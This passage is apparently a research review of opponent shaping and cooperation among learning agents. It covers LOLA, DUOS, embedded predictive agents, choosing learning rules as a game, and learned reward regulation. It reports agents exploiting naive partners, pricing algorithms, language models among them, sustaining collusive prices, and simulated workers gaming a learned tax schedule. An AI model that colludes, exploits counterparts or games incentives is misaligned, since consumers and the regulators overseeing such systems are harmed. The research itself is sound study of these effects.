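In the added term, ∇₂V₁ is how the agent's reward changes with the partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how the direction of the partner's learning changes with the agent's policy. The agent thus shifts its policy so that the partner will learn something that raises the agent's reward.

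In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the added term is zero if neither agent can respond to past moves. The partner gains 1 by defecting no matter what the agent does, so the agent cannot influence what the partner learns. If policies can depend on the last round, the agent can make cooperation more attractive to its partner by reciprocating more strongly, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model.

Foerster and his co-authors used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, and pairs of LOLA learners with −1.06, mostly by learning Tit-for-Tat. In Coins, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading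 its parameters directly.

They also paired different rules with each other. Each row of the table gives one rule's average reward per round. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

| Rule | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

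An agent using LOLA earns more than a naive learner against every partner in the table. When both agents use LOLA, neither gains by switching to either of the other two rules, so both using LOLA is an equilibrium among the three. Foerster and colleagues expected that a rule that isn't gradient-based might be able to exploit LOLA.

### From LOLA to rules discovered by machine

When two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each learner tries to shape its partner without expecting to be shaped. COLA replaces the assumption with updates that are consistent with each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists further weaknesses: LOLA has to know the partner's learning rule, its estimates are noisy, and it looks only one update ahead. An alternative called M-FOS treats the whole course of the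 partner's learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to influence it.

Advantage Alignment gets a similar effect from a simpler formula, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. With two players, agent i replaces its advantage at time t with

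Aᵢ(t) + βγ [ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k) ] Aⱼ(t)

where the sum runs over earlier steps, Aⱼ is the partner's advantage and β is a weight. If recent play has gone well for the agent, the bracket is positive and the agent favours actions that help the partner. If it has gone badly, the agent favours actions that hurt the partner.

Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning, with no special rule, by training them with a varied pool of partners. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and had to work out from the play which kind of partner it had. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting.

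Their explanation is that an agent trained with varied partners learns to adapt within a game, which makes it open to extortion. To test this, they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative until both cooperated. These results support the explanation, at least for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds.

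In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) trained a neural network, called DUOS, to discover a learning rule. After each match, DUOS receives the moves and its own agent's payoffs, and outputs changes to the agent's policy. It never receives the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule. The researchers trained it to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. Initial training gave 40% of the weight to copies of DUOS, 40% to naive learners, and the rest to partners that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect.

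In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS exploits naive learners. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy throughout, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its play over time, not on the final policy alone. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation. A market would therefore look cooperative if everyone used this rule, but exploitative if one firm used it against naive rivals.

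Lee and colleagues also held a tournament in each of five games. DUOS had the best average score among the four methods that played all five. Although LOLA was nine years old and estimated its partner's policy from observed moves, it still came second of nine in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rankings varied a lot between games. In Chicken, naive learners came second and scored far higher than M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER, which both kept driving straight and repeatedly crashed into others that did not yield. DUOS came third in Chicken, but first when SHAPER did not take part. In Coins, DUOS learned a rule practically the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning.

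Lee and colleagues excluded Advantage Alignment and *LOQA* (2024), another rule that uses estimates of the partner's values, because neither passed their reproduction checks. Piche and colleagues' results with language models come from separate work, but the failure of these checks is a good reason to repeat them.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that models a partner who is modelling it has to include itself in the model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) develops a mathematical framework for this. Its "embedded" agents predict their own actions along with everything else and update both kinds of prediction by Bayes' rule, whereas standard theory treats an agent's policy as separate from the world it predicts.

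An embedded agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Suppose it plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 and believes its partner will make the same choice with probability s. It expects 3s from cooperating and s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s from defecting, so cooperating looks better when s is above 2/3. With an exact copy, s is 1, and the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

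This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, and it recommends defecting even against a copy, because the choice doesn't affect what the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view. They prove that their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's policy is a best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The proof assumes that each agent's initial beliefs assign some probability to the true description of the world, including the agents in it.

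They construct idealised agents that satisfy this assumption, but a real program could only approximate them. Whether such a program should cooperate also depends on how similar its partner is. Two copies of one language model may well reason alike, but two firms' pricing programs may have little in common except their purpose.

### Two designers choose a rule

Choosing a learning rule can itself be a game, played by the designers of the agents. Suppose two designers each give their agent either a selfish learner or Tit-for-Tat. The agents then play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, without discounting or knowing when the game will end. Each designer wants the highest total for their own agent.

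The totals depend on how a selfish learner reacts to Tit-for-Tat. It might choose each action only for that round's payoff and always defect, or it might defect for 20 rounds, learn that its partner copies it, and cooperate from then on. In both cases, two selfish learners defect against each other throughout.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's total if selfish learners always defect | First agent's total if selfish learners notice reciprocity |
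| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | Selfish | 100 | 100 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Selfish | 99 | 260 |
| Selfish | Tit-for-Tat | 103 | 260 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Tit-for-Tat | 300 | 300 |

If selfish learners always defect, the designers face a Stag Hunt. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose selfish learners or for both to choose Tit-for-Tat. The selfish equilibrium is worse for both designers, and it is fragile. Compared with a selfish learner, Tit-for-Tat scores only 1 point less against a selfish learner and 197 points more against Tit-for-Tat, so a designer should choose it if the chance that the other has chosen it is above 1 in 198. If selfish learners notice reciprocity, Tit-for-Tat is the better choice whatever the other designer does, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose it.

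The right advice about meeting a selfish learner therefore depends on how that learner behaves, which can't be worked out from the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. Someone has to run the learner or analyse it, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did when they trained a selfish agent against their reciprocator.

When Shoham and colleagues wrote of learning rules in equilibrium with one another, they meant an equilibrium of this larger game. The only example they knew of was in a 2002 paper by Brafman and Tennenholtz. Foerster and colleagues' table is a small example from deep learning. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to pricing. In its game, a firm chooses a type of pretrained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it during play, and the researchers estimated the payoffs by simulation.

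When firms had equal costs, all three kinds of algorithm tested (Q-learning, language models and UCB, a method that favours actions it has tried less often) had at least one equilibrium with prices above the competitive level. High prices can therefore persist even if firms choose their algorithms rationally. When costs differed, rational choice greatly reduced collusion among Q-learners, whereas Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion persisted despite unequal costs when both firms were assigned the same algorithm. Shorter interactions also reduced collusion. A self-play result can thus describe a market in which firms would have reason to switch algorithms.

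### Regulating instead of predicting

In the title of their August 2026 paper, Caftory and colleagues ask why anyone should study emergent behaviour when they can regulate it. Their method replaces the agents' rewards with learned ones:

1. The agents play an episode of the harvesting game, and a program scores the whole group on a chosen metric, such as efficiency or equality.
2. The program compares pairs of episodes and records which one scored higher.
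3. A neural network assigns a reward to each observation and action. It trains until the better episode in each pair usually has the larger total. If two episodes have totals of 12 and 10, the network gives the first an 88% probability of being the better one, from the formula e¹² / (e¹² + e¹⁰).
4. Each agent trains on the network's rewards for what it sees and does, instead of on the apples it eats.

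With the learned rewards, PPO learners escaped the tragedy of the commons in both versions of the method. In the version that compares whole episodes, the network learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no other apples around it, although it was not given the information that apples regrow faster near other apples. The version that compares individual agents' records showed no such difference. In that version, rewarding efficiency alone let equality decline, but rewarding the product of efficiency and equality kept equality high without reducing efficiency.

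These are good results for a designer who controls what every agent maximises, but they come from five runs per condition in a single environment, and Caftory and his co-authors call the method a proof of concept. A comparison with a common reward would be informative, since a common reward is a much simpler change and raised returns about fivefold or more in Guo and colleagues' harvesting games.

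The paper is less convincing as an argument against studying emergent behaviour. A regulator first has to know whether intervention is necessary, and in the paper's own results that depends on the learner. Deep Q-learners eventually restored the commons, but PPO learners given the same reward for apples did not. The learned rewards have been tested only on PPO, so their effect on other learners is unknown.

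In a simulator, the method needs no prediction in advance because it corrects the rewards based on how agents respond, and the commons can collapse repeatedly without real harm. A fishery authority can't do this with real fish, so it would have to train the rewards on simulated fishers and would need evidence that real ones learn similarly. The authority also couldn't replace what fishers want, only add taxes, quotas or payments to their existing interests. Caftory and his co-authors mention earlier work on learned tax schedules, the AI Economist, in which the simulated workers found ways to game the tax.

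*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explicitly builds a prediction of how other agents will learn into its learning rule. Its agents can give each other rewards. In a two-player version of the paper's Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can leave through a door and get 10. Both would benefit if the second agent gave the first 2 for pulling the lever. But an ordinary reinforcement learner has difficulty discovering this, because the reward it gives changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes. The paper's agents instead calculate how giving a reward will change the recipient's next update, and how that change will affect their own reward. Two such agents provably converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without memory.

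Incentives that work for one set of payoffs may not work for another. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that Yang and colleagues' method achieved high cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma but did worse when they rescaled the payoffs, even though the dilemma was the same. In their own method, agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the incentives scale with the payoffs. They prove that this makes cooperation worthwhile for each agent, but note that the proof does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

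### Inequity aversion as a model and as a design

Inequity aversion shows how one formula can serve both kinds of question. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed it in 1999 as an account of human preferences, and in 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues added it to the rewards of reinforcement learners in sequential social dilemmas. With two players, an agent that earns r₁ while its partner earns r₂ experiences

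u₁ = r₁ − a max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − b max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

where a measures its dislike of being behind and b its dislike of being ahead.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, this changes only the outcomes where one player defects. The defector's 4 becomes 4 − 4b and the cooperator's 0 becomes −4a. If b is above 1/4, a player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any a and b, since cooperating with a defector is now even worse than before. A player should cooperate only if its partner does so with a probability above

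(1 + 4a) / (4a + 4b)

With b at 0.5, this is 50% if a is 0 and 75% if a is also 0.5. Disliking being behind therefore makes cooperation harder to reach in this game. Altmann and colleagues found that inequity aversion needed careful tuning and did not produce cooperation in either version of their Prisoner's Dilemma.

A researcher modelling people has to measure a and b, and a poor fit counts against the model even if the simulated agents cooperate well. The later Clean Up experiment gave such evidence, because hiding players' identities changed how people behaved, which inequity aversion alone does not predict. A designer can choose a and b whether or not anyone has such preferences. Lerer and Peysakhovich treat inequity aversion in both ways. They cite it as a reason people may not regard the highest total reward as the cooperative outcome, and they suggest training the reciprocator's cooperative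 policy on it when the agent has to interact with people. That design would rely on the descriptive claim, because it would help only if the agent's standard of fairness were close enough to its partner's.
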